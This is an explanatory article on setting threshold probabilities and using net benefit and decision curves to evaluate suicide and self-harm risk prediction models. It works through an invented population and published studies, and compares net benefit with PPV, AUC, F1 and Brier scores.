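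The same patients kept reappearing on HealthPartners' weekly list. Case managers said that some of them already had every available service. Another call to these patients costs as much as the first but may not lower their risk at all, so the threshold for calling them is very high whatever their score. HealthPartners eventually let case managers decide whether to repeat the risk assessment.

Clinicians also described fatigue from the number of alerts and worried about being sued if they failed to act on one. Alert fatigue is hard to capture in c, which is a fixed cost per contact. If each extra flag makes a clinician less attentive to the others, the cost of a contact rises with the length of the list.

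Patients worried about different harms. In *Patient expectations of and experiences with a suicide risk identification algorithm*, Yarborough, Stumbo and colleagues (2022) interviewed 62 patients from the same three health systems. Two-thirds (42) reacted positively to the idea of predicting suicide risk from health records. But 13 mentioned, without being asked, that contact could cause anxiety or suicidal thoughts. Thirteen, including one of the same patients, feared that it would lead to coercive treatment or legal trouble, and some of them had already been through an involuntary admission or a police welfare check. The study recorded these fears but did not measure harms, and fewer than half of the people invited took part. Still, patients who expect coercion may avoid care or hide suicidal thoughts, so contacting them could make them harder to help later.

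Including such harms requires estimating how often they happen and how bad they are. As an invented example, suppose one call in 100 did harm equivalent to $10,000. That would add $100 to c and raise the threshold for calls from 0.78% to about 1.2%.

Contact can also help people who were never going to make an attempt, which lowers c. Seyedsalehi and Fazel argue that a low PPV may not be a problem if being flagged does no harm and the intervention has other benefits.

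### Telephone calls and involuntary admission

Involuntary admission is far more expensive than a call and deprives the patient of liberty. Suppose it did harm equivalent to $10,000 and halved the risk of an attempt. Both figures are invented, and the second is optimistic. With L at $130,000, the threshold would be about 15%, roughly 20 times the threshold for calls.

Involuntary admission may not lower the risk for everyone who is admitted. *A Danger to Self and Others* (Emanuel, Welle and Bolotnyy, 2025) studied people whom some physicians would have admitted and others would not. Patients were assigned to physicians at random, which allowed a comparison of similar people who were and were not admitted. *Groundbreaking Analysis Upends Our Understanding of Psychiatric Holds*, in Psychiatry at the Margins, reports that admission made these people more likely to die by suicide or overdose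 in the following months, and more likely to face criminal charges. If r is negative, no threshold exists, because a higher risk only makes the intervention more harmful.

That result covers only the cases on which physicians disagree, and other patients may benefit. *Suicide Risk Following Psychiatric Hospitalization* describes a study of veterans in which admission reduced later attempts among those who had attempted suicide within the past day. It made no difference for those whose attempt was two to seven days earlier, or who had only thought about suicide. Most other studies have found a higher risk of suicide after involuntary care, according to *Suicide after involuntary psychiatric care*, but they are prone to selection bias because the patients admitted were already more ill.

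A risk cutoff chosen for calls cannot justify a more forceful intervention. If a clinician learns during a call that a patient is in immediate danger, the clinician should compare the patient's updated, higher risk with the higher threshold for admission.

The same logic applies to smaller steps. *Predicting documented prior intentional self-harm in emergency departments* evaluates a model that flags patients likely to have a record of past self-harm, with a PPV of 25.6%. If a flag prompts the clinician to ask one more question, a false positive takes only about 30 seconds of their time. If a flag triggers a formal psychiatric consultation, about three-quarters of those consultations would go to patients with no such record.

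### Whose values set the threshold

Two people who agree on the risk and on the effect of an intervention can still have different thresholds. Djulbegovic and colleagues cite evidence that some patients would accept 22 extra bleeds to avoid one clot, while others consider a bleed and a clot equally bad. The threshold for taking rivaroxaban is about 0.3% for the first group and 5.9% for the second. Wynants and colleagues note that physicians tend to judge such outcomes differently from patients, and that patients' views matter more.

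In suicide prevention, a patient who has had police come to their home may value a call very differently from one who has been hoping someone would check on them. Clinicians' thresholds vary too. Seyedsalehi and Fazel suggest that a clinician might require a higher risk before referring or admitting a patient who has strong social support.

A clinician who fears a lawsuit over a missed suicide has a reason to act at a lower risk than the patient would choose. *Suicide Risk Following Psychiatric Hospitalization* describes institutions that use risk assessment mainly to manage their own liability, and so admit patients who may have little to gain. If the threshold is meant to reflect the patient's interests, L should not include protection from lawsuits.

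When a model scores a whole population, the health system has to choose one threshold before it knows what any patient prefers, though it can still let people opt out of later calls.

### When nobody can measure the costs

One objection is that no one can reliably value distress, lost trust or a life. Health economists also disagree on L. The review *Methodologies Employed in Economic Evaluation of Suicide Prevention Interventions* finds that some studies count suicides averted, others count life-years saved, and others count attempts and suicides together. Reporting a cost per suicide averted avoids valuing the outcome, but someone still has to decide whether that cost is worth paying.

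Vickers, Van Calster and Steyerberg (2016) argue in *Net benefit approaches to the evaluation of prediction models* that an exact threshold is often unnecessary. An analyst can try a range of reasonable thresholds and see whether the best policy changes. In their example, 25 of 100 men have an aggressive prostate cancer, and a new marker would spare 25 men an unnecessary biopsy but miss three of the cancers. Biopsying everyone is the better policy whether a doctor would do 10 or 20 biopsies to find one cancer, so doctors who disagree about that number can still agree on what to do. At a threshold of 20%, or five biopsies per cancer, the marker is better.

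They also show how a urologist might set the range. The urologist in their example would do no more than 10 biopsies to find one aggressive cancer, a threshold of 10%, but knows colleagues who would biopsy at 6% or 7%. This urologist thinks nobody should have a biopsy at a risk below 5%, because that is about the prevalence among 70-year-olds and the biopsy itself causes infection in around 4% of men. Few patients would refuse a biopsy if their risk were above 20%, so the range is 5% to 20%. The model is of no use to a doctor who cannot give even a rough range, because that doctor has no way to act on a predicted risk.

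The ranges for suicide and self-harm are much lower. *Identifying key risk factors for intentional self‐harm, including suicide* predicts self-harm within 30 days among people prescribed opioid agonist treatment, such as methadone, and examines thresholds from 0% to 0.6%. Seyedsalehi and Fazel cite an economic evaluation of OxMIS, which estimates suicide risk in people with severe mental illness. The evaluation used a threshold of 1%, more than six times the 0.15% risk of death required for therapy in the simulation.

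In the invented population, any threshold above 0.5% and up to 3% leads to the same decision: call only the 1,000 people at highest risk. These thresholds cover most of the 0.5% to 4.4% range for follow-up calls. Above 3%, where calls reduce attempts by less than about 4%, the health system should call no one. A manager who sets the threshold at 0.8% and a patient representative who wants 2.5% would therefore draw up the same list.

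## Net benefit and its link to positive predictive value

A threshold probability determines which people are worth contacting. To compare lists of people, a health system also needs net benefit, which measures how much good contacting everyone on a list would do.

### From the threshold to the formula

Take a list with TP true positives and FP false positives. With B again for the good of reaching a case and H for the harm of an unnecessary contact, contacting the whole list is worth TP × B − FP × H. Dividing by B expresses this in cases reached and leaves only the ratio H/B, which equals the odds of the threshold, t/(1 − t). Dividing again by the number of people in the population, n, gives the net benefit:

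NB = TP/n − (FP/n) × t/(1 − t)

The odds work like an exchange rate between unnecessary interventions and cases found. Vickers and colleagues compare net benefit with the net profit of an importer who converts costs in euros into dollars before subtracting them from income. A net benefit of 0.07 is equivalent to finding 7 cases per 100 people with no unnecessary interventions. At a threshold of 10%, 8 cases with 9 unnecessary interventions give this net benefit, as do 10 cases with 27 unnecessary interventions.

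Net benefit can't exceed the base rate, because the best a model can do is reach every case and contact nobody else. It is therefore tiny for a rare event, so the figures below are per 100,000 people. In the invented population, the maximum is 200 per 100,000.

If follow-up calls cut attempts by 17%, reaching 35 future cases prevents only about six attempts. The threshold, t, already accounts for this because it is higher when outreach is less effective.

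The American philosopher Charles Sanders Peirce published the calculation behind net benefit in 1884, long before it had that name, in *The numerical measure of the success of predictions*. *Decision curve analysis revisited* (Rousson and Zumbrunn, 2011) explains that Peirce's "utility of the method" was the average profit per prediction, with a profit for each true positive and a loss for each false positive. Vickers and Elkin divided this average by the profit per true positive, so an analyst needs only the ratio of loss to profit, not the two amounts.

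### The invented population at a threshold of 0.3%

If the outreach is cheap enough to justify a threshold of 0.3%, reaching one case is worth about 332 unnecessary contacts (0.997/0.003). A cutoff of 0.3% flags the same 5,000 people as a cutoff of 0.5%, because nobody's predicted risk is between them. The table also includes the shorter list of 1,000 people at 3% risk.

| Policy | Cases reached | Unnecessary contacts | Those contacts, converted into cases | Net benefit per 100,000 |
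|---|---|---|---|---|
| Contact no one | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Contact the top 1,000 | 30 | 970 | 2.9 | +27.1 |
| Contact the top 5,000 | 50 | 4,950 | 14.9 | +35.1 |
| Contact everyone | 200 | 99,800 | 300.3 | −100.3 |

Net benefit can rank these policies, which the counts of cases and contacts could not do. The list of 5,000 has the highest net benefit of the four, even though its PPV is only 1%, a third of the shorter list's. Contacting everyone reaches all 200 cases but has the lowest net benefit, because the harm from the unnecessary contacts equals the benefit of reaching 300 cases.

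When the usual practice is to contact everyone, it is more natural to ask how many contacts a model saves. Dividing the difference between two net benefits by the odds of t converts it from cases to contacts. The net benefit of contacting the list of 5,000 exceeds that of contacting everyone by 135.4 cases per 100,000, which equals 45,000 unnecessary contacts avoided. A direct count gives the same number. The model spares 94,850 people an unnecessary contact but misses 150 cases. Each missed case offsets 332.3 of the contacts saved, or 49,850 in all, which leaves 45,000.

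This is a net figure, so the model may not reach all 200 cases, but using it is as good as a policy that does and makes 45,000 fewer unnecessary contacts. Vickers and colleagues recommend this version wherever intervening on everyone is the norm, as with prostate biopsies. In their example, using a model at a 10% threshold is equivalent to avoiding about 40 unnecessary biopsies per 100 men without missing a serious cancer.

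Rousson and Zumbrunn derive the same quantity from the opposite starting point and call it the net benefit for the untreated. They also propose adding it to the ordinary net benefit as an overall score. The sum ranks policies correctly, but it adds cases to contacts. In the invented population it would be 35 plus 45,000, so the total would give a reader almost no information about the cases reached.

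### Writing net benefit in terms of PPV

Let s be the share of the population that the model flags. The true positives are then a share s × PPV of the population, and the false positives are s × (1 − PPV). Putting these into the formula gives:

NB = s × [PPV − (1 − PPV) × t/(1 − t)]

Over a common denominator, the part in brackets becomes [PPV × (1 − t) − (1 − PPV) × t]/(1 − t). The terms containing PPV × t cancel, which leaves:

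NB = s × (PPV − t)/(1 − t)

For the list of 5,000, the net benefit is 0.05 × (0.01 − 0.003)/0.997, or 35.1 per 100,000, as before. The link between net benefit and positive predictive value was already known, and *Why Decision Curves Go Above or Below Treat-All and Treat-None* (Hoessly, 2026) uses it to explain when a model has a higher net benefit than treating everyone or treating no one.

Contacting the people on a list has a higher net benefit than contacting no one if and only if the list's PPV is above t, because s and 1 − t are both positive. The required PPV may therefore be very low. If finding one case is worth making 332 unnecessary contacts, a PPV of 0.31% is enough.

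The comparison with contacting everyone depends on the people the model leaves out. Contacting everyone means adding the unflagged people to the list, and that is worthwhile only if their event rate is above t. The gap is:

NB of the list − NB of contacting everyone = (1 − s) × (t − event rate among the unflagged)/(1 − t)

In the invented population, 150 of the 95,000 unflagged people are future cases, a rate of 0.16%. Contacting only the 5,000 flagged people therefore has a higher net benefit than contacting everyone or no one at any threshold between 0.16% and 1%. At a threshold of 0.1%, it would have a net benefit of 45.0 per 100,000, compared with 100.1 for contacting everyone. At 2%, it would be worse than contacting no one.

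PPV alone doesn't show which of two lists has the higher net benefit, because net benefit also depends on s, the share of people flagged. The shorter list has three times the PPV of the longer one, but its net benefit is lower at a threshold of 0.3% because it leaves out 4,000 people whose 0.5% risk is above that threshold.

### When the average hides people below the threshold

As in the costing of follow-up calls, a high-risk minority can pull a list's average risk above the threshold. If the threshold rises to 0.9%, one case is worth about 110 unnecessary contacts. The list of 5,000 still has a positive net benefit, +5.0 per 100,000, because its PPV of 1% is above the threshold. But the 4,000 people at 0.5% account for 20 cases and 3,980 unnecessary contacts, a net benefit of −16.1 per 100,000. Dropping them raises the list's net benefit to +21.2.

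The PPV formula applies to any group as well as to a whole list. A group that makes up a share s of the population and has an event rate of r adds s × (r − t)/(1 − t) to the net benefit, which is negative if r is below t. The best list therefore contains everyone whose risk is at least t and nobody else. This is why decision curve analysis uses t both as the cutoff for flagging people and to weight false positives. If a health system sets its cutoff in some other way, such as by rank, its list can have a higher net benefit than flagging everyone or no one and still be much too long.

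It can also have one that is too short. The next table applies a threshold of 0.15% to the twelve-month results of the 2020 veterans' model. This threshold is the yearly risk of death that justified therapy in the simulation by Ross and colleagues. Neither study includes this calculation.

| Discharges contacted | Sensitivity | Net benefit per 100,000 discharges |
|---|---|---|
| Top 5% | 22.4% | +55 |
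| Top 20% | 55.3% | +125 |
| Top 60% | 90.3% | +163 |
| Everyone | 100% | +130 |

Offering therapy only to the top 5% has the lowest net benefit of these four policies, even though that group's PPV of 1.2% is eight times the threshold. The other 95% have a rate of about 0.23%, which is also above the threshold, so offering therapy to every discharged veteran would be better, and offering it to the top 60% would be better still. The PPV of the top 5% alone doesn't show that the list is too short. However, the threshold comes from primary care and may not suit these patients, some of whom may already be in therapy, and few hospitals could treat so many.

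Averages can also hide differences between groups. Hoessly constructs a population of 50 men and 50 women with a threshold of 50%. The model gives half of them a risk of 80% and the other half 20%, both correct on average. But among the people given 80%, the ten men have a true risk of 40% and the forty women 90%. Among those given 20%, the forty men have a true risk of 10% and the ten women 60%. In the whole population, the model does better than flagging everyone or no one. Yet the men would do better if it flagged none of them, and the women would do better if it flagged them all.

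### Why other measures can disagree

Several familiar measures also summarize a model's performance in a single number. The table shows two of them, Youden's index and F1 (both explained below), for the two invented lists.

| List | Youden's index | F1 | Net benefit, t = 0.3% | Net benefit, t = 0.9% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Top 1,000 | 0.14 | 0.050 | +27.1 | +21.2 |
| Top 5,000 | 0.20 | 0.019 | +35.1 | +5.0 |

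Youden's index is higher for the longer list, and F1 is higher for the shorter one. Neither measure changes with the threshold, although which list is better depends on it. Accuracy, the share of people a policy classifies correctly, doesn't help either, because it is 99.8% for contacting no one and 94.9% for the list of 5,000.

Youden's index (sensitivity + specificity − 1) equals the net benefit divided by the base rate when the threshold t equals the base rate. Choosing the cutoff with the highest Youden's index therefore implicitly sets t to the base rate. For an event with a base rate of 0.2%, this treats finding one case as worth 499 unnecessary contacts, whether the contact is a letter or an involuntary admission.

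Rousson and Zumbrunn show the effect in data on 4,658 people from the Framingham Heart Study, 30% of whom died of coronary heart disease within 30 years. The cutoff with the highest Youden's index was a risk of 30.6%. When they kept that cutoff and varied the threshold, the net benefit soon fell below that of treating everyone or treating no one.

The AUC does not account for the burden of a contact. *The F score ranks diagnostic tests and prediction models inconsistently* (Assel and Vickers, 2025) compares hypothetical tests for a cancer that 20% of patients have. One test has a sensitivity of 60%, a specificity of 90% and an AUC of 0.75. Another has a sensitivity of 95%, a specificity of 50% and an AUC of 0.725. At a threshold of 5%, the second test has a higher net benefit than the first (0.169 compared with 0.116), despite its lower AUC. The first test is also worse than a biopsy for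 every patient, which has a net benefit of 0.158.

For rare events the reversal usually goes the other way. Suppose the base rate is 0.2% and the threshold is 0.8%, roughly the figure for follow-up calls, and consider two hypothetical models that each give only two scores, high and low. The first has a sensitivity of 90% and a specificity of 70%, so its AUC is 0.80. Per 100,000 people, it reaches 180 cases but makes 29,940 unnecessary contacts, for a net benefit of −61. The second has a sensitivity of 40% and a specificity of 98%, so its AUC is 0.69. It reaches 80 cases with 1,996 unnecessary contacts, for a net benefit of +64. A health system that chose by AUC would pick the first model, even though contacting no one would give a higher net benefit of zero.

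Both reversals follow from one ratio, the odds of the threshold divided by the odds of the base rate. This ratio is how many points of sensitivity one point of specificity is worth. It is about 0.2 in the cancer example, so sensitivity matters far more there, and about 4 in the rare-event example. A point of specificity is worth more than a point of sensitivity whenever the threshold is above the base rate, as it is for most outreach that takes a clinician's time.

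F1, a common measure in machine learning, is the harmonic mean of PPV and sensitivity. It gives the two equal weight and ignores true negatives. Van Calster and colleagues assessed 32 measures on two criteria. The correct probabilities should get the best expected score, and the measure should either leave out the consequences of errors entirely or weigh them properly. F1 was the only measure that failed both.

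A variant called Fβ gives sensitivity more weight as β increases. Assel and Vickers found that β had to be above about 2.4 to rank their cancer tests correctly at a base rate of 20%, and that the suitable value changed with the base rate. They define the correct ranking by the number of extra biopsies per extra cancer found, which is itself a net benefit calculation, and Vickers helped to invent decision curve analysis. Their comparison therefore can't independently show that net benefit is correct. But anyone who accepts that a doctor should do at most ten biopsies to find one cancer must also accept that ranking, and F1 reverses most of it.

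The Brier score is the average squared difference between the predicted risk and the outcome, which counts as 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. Lower scores are better, and they reflect both ranking and calibration. *The Brier score does not evaluate the clinical utility of diagnostic tests* (Assel, Sjoberg and Vickers, 2017) compares two tests for a dangerous but easily treated condition with a base rate of 20%. The test with 50% sensitivity and 95% specificity has a better Brier score than the test with 95% sensitivity and 50% specificity, 0.14 against 0.41. But at a threshold of 5%, the more sensitive test has the higher net benefit, 0.169 against 0.098, and it is clearly the better choice if missing the condition can be fatal.

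Flores, Schiff and colleagues (2025), in *A Consequentialist Critique of Binary Classification Evaluation*, reply that the Brier score and net benefit are based on the same loss. They prove that the Brier score is the average loss from a model's decisions over every threshold from 0% to 100%, weighted equally. Net benefit is a rescaled version of that loss at a single threshold. They attribute the Brier score's fault to averaging over thresholds that no clinician would use, and propose a version that covers only a plausible range.

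This matters a lot for suicide prevention, where the plausible thresholds for a call span only a few percentage points at the bottom of the scale. In the invented population, the model's Brier score is only 0.4% better than that of assigning everyone a 0.2% risk. But at a threshold of 0.3%, the model's net benefit is +35.1, compared with 0 for the best policy without it.

### Net benefit and cost-effectiveness analysis

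Decision curve analysis needs only a reasonable range of thresholds, without the figures for costs, treatment effects and the value of health that a cost-effectiveness analysis requires. Vickers, Cronin and colleagues (2008), in *Extensions to decision curve analysis*, present this as the method's main advantage, since researchers can apply it directly to the data they used to test a model.

Net benefit and a direct sum of costs and benefits agree when they use the same inputs. At the 0.78% threshold for follow-up calls, the list of 5,000 has a net benefit of 11.07 cases per 100,000. On the same figures, reaching a future case is worth about $21,800 after subtracting the cost of the call. Multiplying the two gives about $241,000, which matches the net gain from adding up the costs and benefits of each call. Net benefit expresses this gain in cases instead of dollars.

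A full analysis can include factors that a single threshold leaves out, such as how long protection lasts and how uncertain the treatment effect is. Vickers and colleagues suggest that a clear result from a decision curve, such as a model with no benefit at any reasonable threshold, may make the full analysis unnecessary. If the result is close, the full analysis may be worth doing.

The basic formula also ignores the cost and risk of using the model. To account for these, Vickers and colleagues ask how many people an investigator would put through a perfect test to find one case, then subtract one divided by that number from the net benefit. This suits tests that carry a risk or cost for each patient. A model that reads existing health records costs little per person but still needs software and staff to maintain it. If maintenance cost a hypothetical $50,000 a year for 100,000 patients,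 that would be equivalent to 2.3 cases, and the net benefit of the 5,000 calls would drop from 11.1 to 8.8.

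## How to draw and read a decision curve for a rare outcome

Net benefit depends on the threshold, and reasonable people choose different thresholds. A decision curve plots the net benefit of each policy over a range of them. Vickers and Elkin's *Decision curve analysis* (2006) first drew one for models that predict whether prostate cancer has invaded the seminal vesicles. Vickers, Cronin and colleagues (2008) later set out the procedure as a list. It needs only each person's predicted risk and outcome:

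1. Choose a threshold probability, t.
2. Flag everyone whose predicted risk is at or above t.
3. Count the true positives and false positives.
4. Calculate the net benefit, weighting the false positives by t/(1 − t).
5. Repeat for other thresholds across a range.
6. Do the same for any other model, and for contacting everyone, which amounts to giving each person a predicted risk of 100%. Contacting no one has a net benefit of zero at every threshold, so its line is the horizontal axis.

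The predictions should be for people whose data were not used to build the model. To show why, Vickers and colleagues describe a model built from 20 columns of random numbers for 500 patients, a tenth of whom have the event. Tested on those same patients, the model typically has an AUC of about 0.70, though it would do no better than chance on anyone else. Researchers with too little data to set some aside can use cross-validation. They build the model on nine-tenths of the patients, predict risk for the remaining tenth, and repeat with a different tenth each time until every patient has a prediction from a model built without their data.

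### The curve for the invented population

The table applies the procedure to the invented population. Net benefits are per 100,000 people.

| Threshold | Unnecessary contacts worth one case | People the model flags | Model | Contact everyone | Same 5,000 people at every threshold |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 999 | 100,000 | 100.1 | 100.1 | 45.0 |
| 0.2% | 499 | 5,000 | 40.1 | 0 | 40.1 |
| 0.5% | 199 | 5,000 | 25.1 | −301.5 | 25.1 |
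| 1% | 99 | 1,000 | 20.2 | −808.1 | 0 |
| 2% | 49 | 1,000 | 10.2 | −1,836.7 | −51.0 |
| 5% | 19 | 0 | 0 | −5,052.6 | −210.5 |

On a decision curve, the best policy at your threshold is the one whose line is highest at that point on the horizontal axis.

A manager willing to make up to 999 unnecessary calls to reach one case has a threshold of 0.1% and should call everyone. The model's lowest prediction, 0.16%, is above that threshold, so its line coincides with the line for calling everyone. At 0.2%, the base rate, the harm of calling everyone cancels the good, while the model has a net benefit of 40.1 per 100,000, equivalent to finding about 40 future cases with no unnecessary calls. At 1%, the model flags only the 1,000 people at highest predicted risk, and its net benefit is 20.2. At 5%, it flags no one, so its line meets the line for calling no one.

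The model therefore beats both simple policies at thresholds between 0.16% and 3%, and it is never worse than either.

The last column shows the net benefit if an analyst forgets to move the cutoff. The same top 5,000 people stay on the list at every threshold, and only the weight on unnecessary contacts changes. The net benefit is zero at a threshold of 1% and −51.0 at 2%, so the model looks harmful at the higher threshold. But someone with a threshold of 2% would never call the 4,000 people whose risk is 0.5%, and dropping them raises the net benefit to +10.2. Plotting this fixed list is right only if the health system would contact the same 5,000 people at every threshold. A yes/no rule, such as "in hospital for an overdose in the past year", always selects the same people because it has no cutoff to move.

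### Choosing the range before looking

The analyst should settle the range of thresholds before seeing any results. The 2008 paper used a model for 740 men with a raised result on a prostate blood test, about a quarter of whom had cancer. The model had a higher net benefit than a biopsy for everyone at thresholds above about 10%, and a higher net benefit than a biopsy for no one at thresholds up to about 90%. The paper treated only thresholds from 10% to 40% as relevant, because a man who would accept a biopsy only if his risk were at least 50% would be considering an unnecessary biopsy as bad as a missed cancer.

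For outreach, an analyst could ask staff how many people they would be willing to phone to reach one who would otherwise attempt suicide, given how much a call is likely to help. An answer of 200 means a threshold of 0.5%, and 25 means 4%. The trial evidence on follow-up calls gave a similar range, 0.5% to 4.4%, for attempts within a year.

A model that predicts death by suicide needs a lower range of thresholds than one that predicts attempts. If 8.8% of attempts are fatal, as in the primary care simulation, the same calls correspond to thresholds of about 0.04% to 0.4% for death.

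The analyst has to name the action the model will guide, such as outreach, before drawing the curve, because the sensible range of threshold probabilities depends on that action. *Seven Common Errors in Decision Curve Analysis* (2023) lists failure to specify a decision as the first error, with an exception for general prognostic models that patients use for many personal choices.

Once the range is fixed, the reader checks whether the model has the highest net benefit across all of it. If it does, people with different values can all use the model. If its net benefit is highest in only part of the range, Vickers and colleagues advise in their 2019 guide that its benefit is unproven, or that it suits only settings where a narrower range applies.

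### Making a rare outcome visible

Many published decision curves show threshold probabilities from 0% to 100%. On such a plot 15 centimetres wide, the range where the invented model beats both simple policies would occupy about 4 millimetres, and the 0.04% to 0.4% range for deaths about half a millimetre, so the reader would see only a line lying on the axis.

The vertical scale causes the same problem. *Seven Common Errors* recommends cutting the plot off just below zero, typically at −0.01, because the size of a negative net benefit matters little. For the invented population, −0.01 is −1,000 per 100,000, while the most any model could achieve is +200. Five-sixths of the plot would be empty space below zero. A lower limit of about −20 per 100,000 would still show where a line crosses zero.

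For an outcome this rare, the thresholds should also be spaced 0.05 percentage points apart or closer. The tutorial *Survival analysis using machine learning in transplantation* includes code that calculates net benefit at every whole percentage point, which would give two useful thresholds for the invented model, at 1% and 2%. *Seven Common Errors* suggests steps of 2.5 percentage points, with smoothing to remove bumps due to chance, on an axis that runs to 40%.

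Hoessly suggests drawing a PPV curve next to the decision curve, because net benefit shrinks towards zero at higher thresholds and becomes hard to read. The PPV curve plots the event rate among flagged people at each threshold. A diagonal line marks where PPV equals the threshold, and the model beats contacting no one wherever its curve is above that line. In the invented population at a threshold of 2%, the net benefit is 0.0001 in the usual units, which looks negligible, but the PPV is 3%, clearly above the diagonal.

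Hoessly adds a dotted line for the comparison with contacting everyone. Its height is t + (b − t)/s, where t is the threshold, b is the base rate and s is the share of people flagged. When t is above b, the second term is negative, so the dotted line is below the diagonal. For most outreach that takes a clinician's time, t is above b, so a reader needs to check only the diagonal there.

A PPV curve, however, doesn't show how many people the model flags, so a PPV of 3% looks the same for ten people as for 1,000. Hoessly also sets the PPV to zero when the model flags nobody, so the invented model's curve would drop to zero at a threshold of 3%, as though the model had failed.

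### Self-harm among people on opioid agonist treatment

The model in *Identifying key risk factors for intentional self‐harm, including suicide* predicts whether a person will die by suicide or have a hospital record of intentional self-harm within 30 days. The researchers used linked records for 46,330 people in New South Wales who had received methadone or buprenorphine. In an average month, about 46 of roughly 28,500 people had one of these events, a base rate of 0.16%. The model's AUC was 0.82.

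On the decision curve, the model did no better than screening everyone at thresholds up to 0.06%. A threshold of 0.06% means accepting about 1,700 unnecessary screenings to find one case, so the model is of no use to anyone willing to accept that many or more. Above 0.06%, the model had a higher net benefit than screening everyone.

At a threshold of 0.15%, the model flagged about 5,160 people a month (18%) and found 69% of the cases. Its net benefit was 0.00098, or 98 net cases per 100,000 people, compared with 31 for screening everyone. Dividing the difference by the threshold odds shows that the model was as good as a policy that missed no cases and avoided about 12,700 of the 28,400 monthly screenings in 2017. The PPV was only about 0.65%, but still more than four times the threshold.

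The researchers also tested simple rules that flagged patients with more than one emergency department visit in six months, a hospital stay for intentional overdose in the past year, or either. All of them did worse than screening everyone at thresholds up to 0.1%. At these thresholds, a missed case counts as much as at least 999 unnecessary screenings, and the rule based on emergency visits captured only 46.7% of events in a sample of the data.

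This is good evidence, with some reservations, that ranking people by predicted risk can avoid a lot of screening. The data used to build the model ran to 2017, the year the curve describes, so the model was probably built and tested on some of the same records, which would make it look better than it is.

The curve also assumes that staff screen all 5,160 flagged people every month, though only about 450 of them were newly flagged in a given month. A service might want to contact only those 450, but the published net benefit does not apply to that policy. The researchers report that 1.18% of the newly flagged self-harmed within three months, seven times the baseline. They seem to have compared a three-month rate with a one-month baseline. The base rate over three months would be about 0.5%, which makes the newly flagged group's risk between two and three times the average.

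The choice of 0.15% is a separate problem. A decision curve takes the threshold as given, so it cannot identify the optimal one, which the researchers say was one of its purposes. A threshold of 0.15% means accepting up to 666 unnecessary screenings to find one case, and the researchers give no estimate of what screening costs or prevents to support this ratio.

### Suicidal thoughts at a university counselling service

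Yamada, Ishitsuka and colleagues (2026) built a model to predict whether students making their first visit to a Japanese university's counselling service will report suicidal thoughts at the first interview (*Development and temporal validation of a screening-based prediction model for suicidal ideation*). The model uses students' answers to an earlier campus-wide survey and how they came to the service. The team developed it on 1,136 students seen from 2017 to 2019 and tested it, unchanged, on 1,286 seen from 2021 to 2023. In the later group, 14.7% of students reported suicidal thoughts, and the model's AUC was 0.74.

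That is a fairer test than the opioid model had, because this model was built without data from the later students. The paper reports that the model had a higher net benefit than intervening with all students or none across "clinically plausible" thresholds, but does not explain why those thresholds are plausible. The threshold marked on the curve, about 13%, maximises Youden's index in the earlier group, and the paper describes it as a reference value, not a rule for clinicians.

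The reported sensitivity at that cutoff is 70% and the specificity is 64%. With the earlier group's base rate of 14.0%, these give a net benefit of 5.2 cases per 100 students at a 13% threshold, compared with 1.1 for intervening with everyone. The model would therefore be useful to a service that would accept about seven unnecessary interventions to reach one student with suicidal thoughts.

Whether a 13% threshold is reasonable depends on the intervention, which the study doesn't specify. It might be reasonable for a long clinical assessment. If the intervention were one more question during the interview, one the service already asks every new student on its intake form, the threshold would be much lower, perhaps 1%. At that threshold, asking everyone would have a net benefit of 13.1 cases per 100 students, compared with 9.5 for keeping the 13% cutoff, which misses three in ten of the students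 with suicidal thoughts.

The paper also suggests using the model to decide which students to approach first. The curve includes only students who came, so it doesn't cover that use. In the later period, the service tried to reach 1,655 students because of high distress scores, and 681 did not respond.

### Common misreadings

More than 1,500 papers mentioned decision curve analysis in their abstracts in 2022, according to *Seven Common Errors*, and mistakes are common enough that papers have been written about them. Capogrosso and Vickers nevertheless concluded in *A systematic review of the literature demonstrates some errors* that authors generally interpret their findings correctly.

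It is a mistake to pick the threshold where the curve is highest, although the transplantation tutorial says this point "can be considered the optimal threshold for decision-making". For a calibrated model, the curve is highest at a threshold of zero, where unnecessary contacts carry no weight, the model flags everyone and the net benefit equals the base rate, so following the advice would always mean contacting everyone.

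A subtler version is to pick the threshold where the model's net benefit most exceeds that of the better simple policy. For a calibrated model, that threshold is always the base rate. Below it, the better simple policy is contacting everyone, whose net benefit falls faster than the model's as the threshold rises. Above it, the better simple policy is contacting no one, whose net benefit stays at zero while the model's keeps falling. A threshold chosen this way therefore depends on how common the event is, not on what a contact costs. In the invented population, the difference peaks at 40.1 when the threshold is 0.2%. The thresholds highlighted in the opioid and counselling studies, 0.15% and 13%, are also close to the base rates in those studies.

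Another mistake is to treat a wide range of thresholds as a sign of great value. *Development and validation of a nutritional risk prediction model*, on patients with ulcerative colitis, reports a higher net benefit than both simple policies from 0.06 to 0.90 and takes this as evidence of clinical utility. Hardly anyone would wait for a 90% risk before offering help with diet, so much of that range is irrelevant. A wide range can also leave out the thresholds that matter. *Seven Common Errors* shows a curve for a cancer model that looks useful at thresholds of 25% to 50%, but is worse than a biopsy for everyone at around 10%, where biopsy thresholds typically lie. The invented model's range is less than three percentage points wide, but it covers most of the plausible thresholds for follow-up calls.

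*Development and validation of prediction models for diabetic retinopathy* defines the reasonable range as the interval between the points where the model's line crosses the treat-all and treat-none lines. By that definition every model is useful throughout its reasonable range, so a decision curve could never show that a model isn't useful.

A good curve also does not prove that patients benefit. It is calculated from predictions and outcomes, usually in people whose scores did not prompt any outreach. The effect of outreach enters only as an assumption, through the threshold. Vickers and colleagues add in their 2016 paper that interpreting net benefit requires assuming doctors and patients will act as their threshold implies, though an anxious doctor may order a biopsy for someone at low risk. They recommend studies that measure how a model affects decisions and patients' health.

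### Decision curves and cost curves

Computer scientists developed a similar plot, the cost curve, which shows a model's expected loss instead of its benefit, so lower is better. Millard, Sperrin and colleagues, in *Evaluating utility of clinical prediction models*, compare decision curves with one type, the Brier curve. It has the same horizontal axis and also moves the cutoff with the threshold. With b as the base rate, its loss is:

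loss = 2 × [(1 − t) × b × (1 − sensitivity) + t × (1 − b) × (1 − specificity)]

Millard and colleagues prove that the two measures are linked by a simple formula:

NB = b − loss / (2 × (1 − t))

In the invented population at a threshold of 1%, the loss per 100,000 is 356 for the model, 396 for contacting no one and 1,996 for contacting everyone. Putting the model's loss into the formula gives a net benefit of 20.2, as in the table. At any given threshold, the policy with the lowest loss also has the highest net benefit, so a health system that has chosen a threshold can use either plot.

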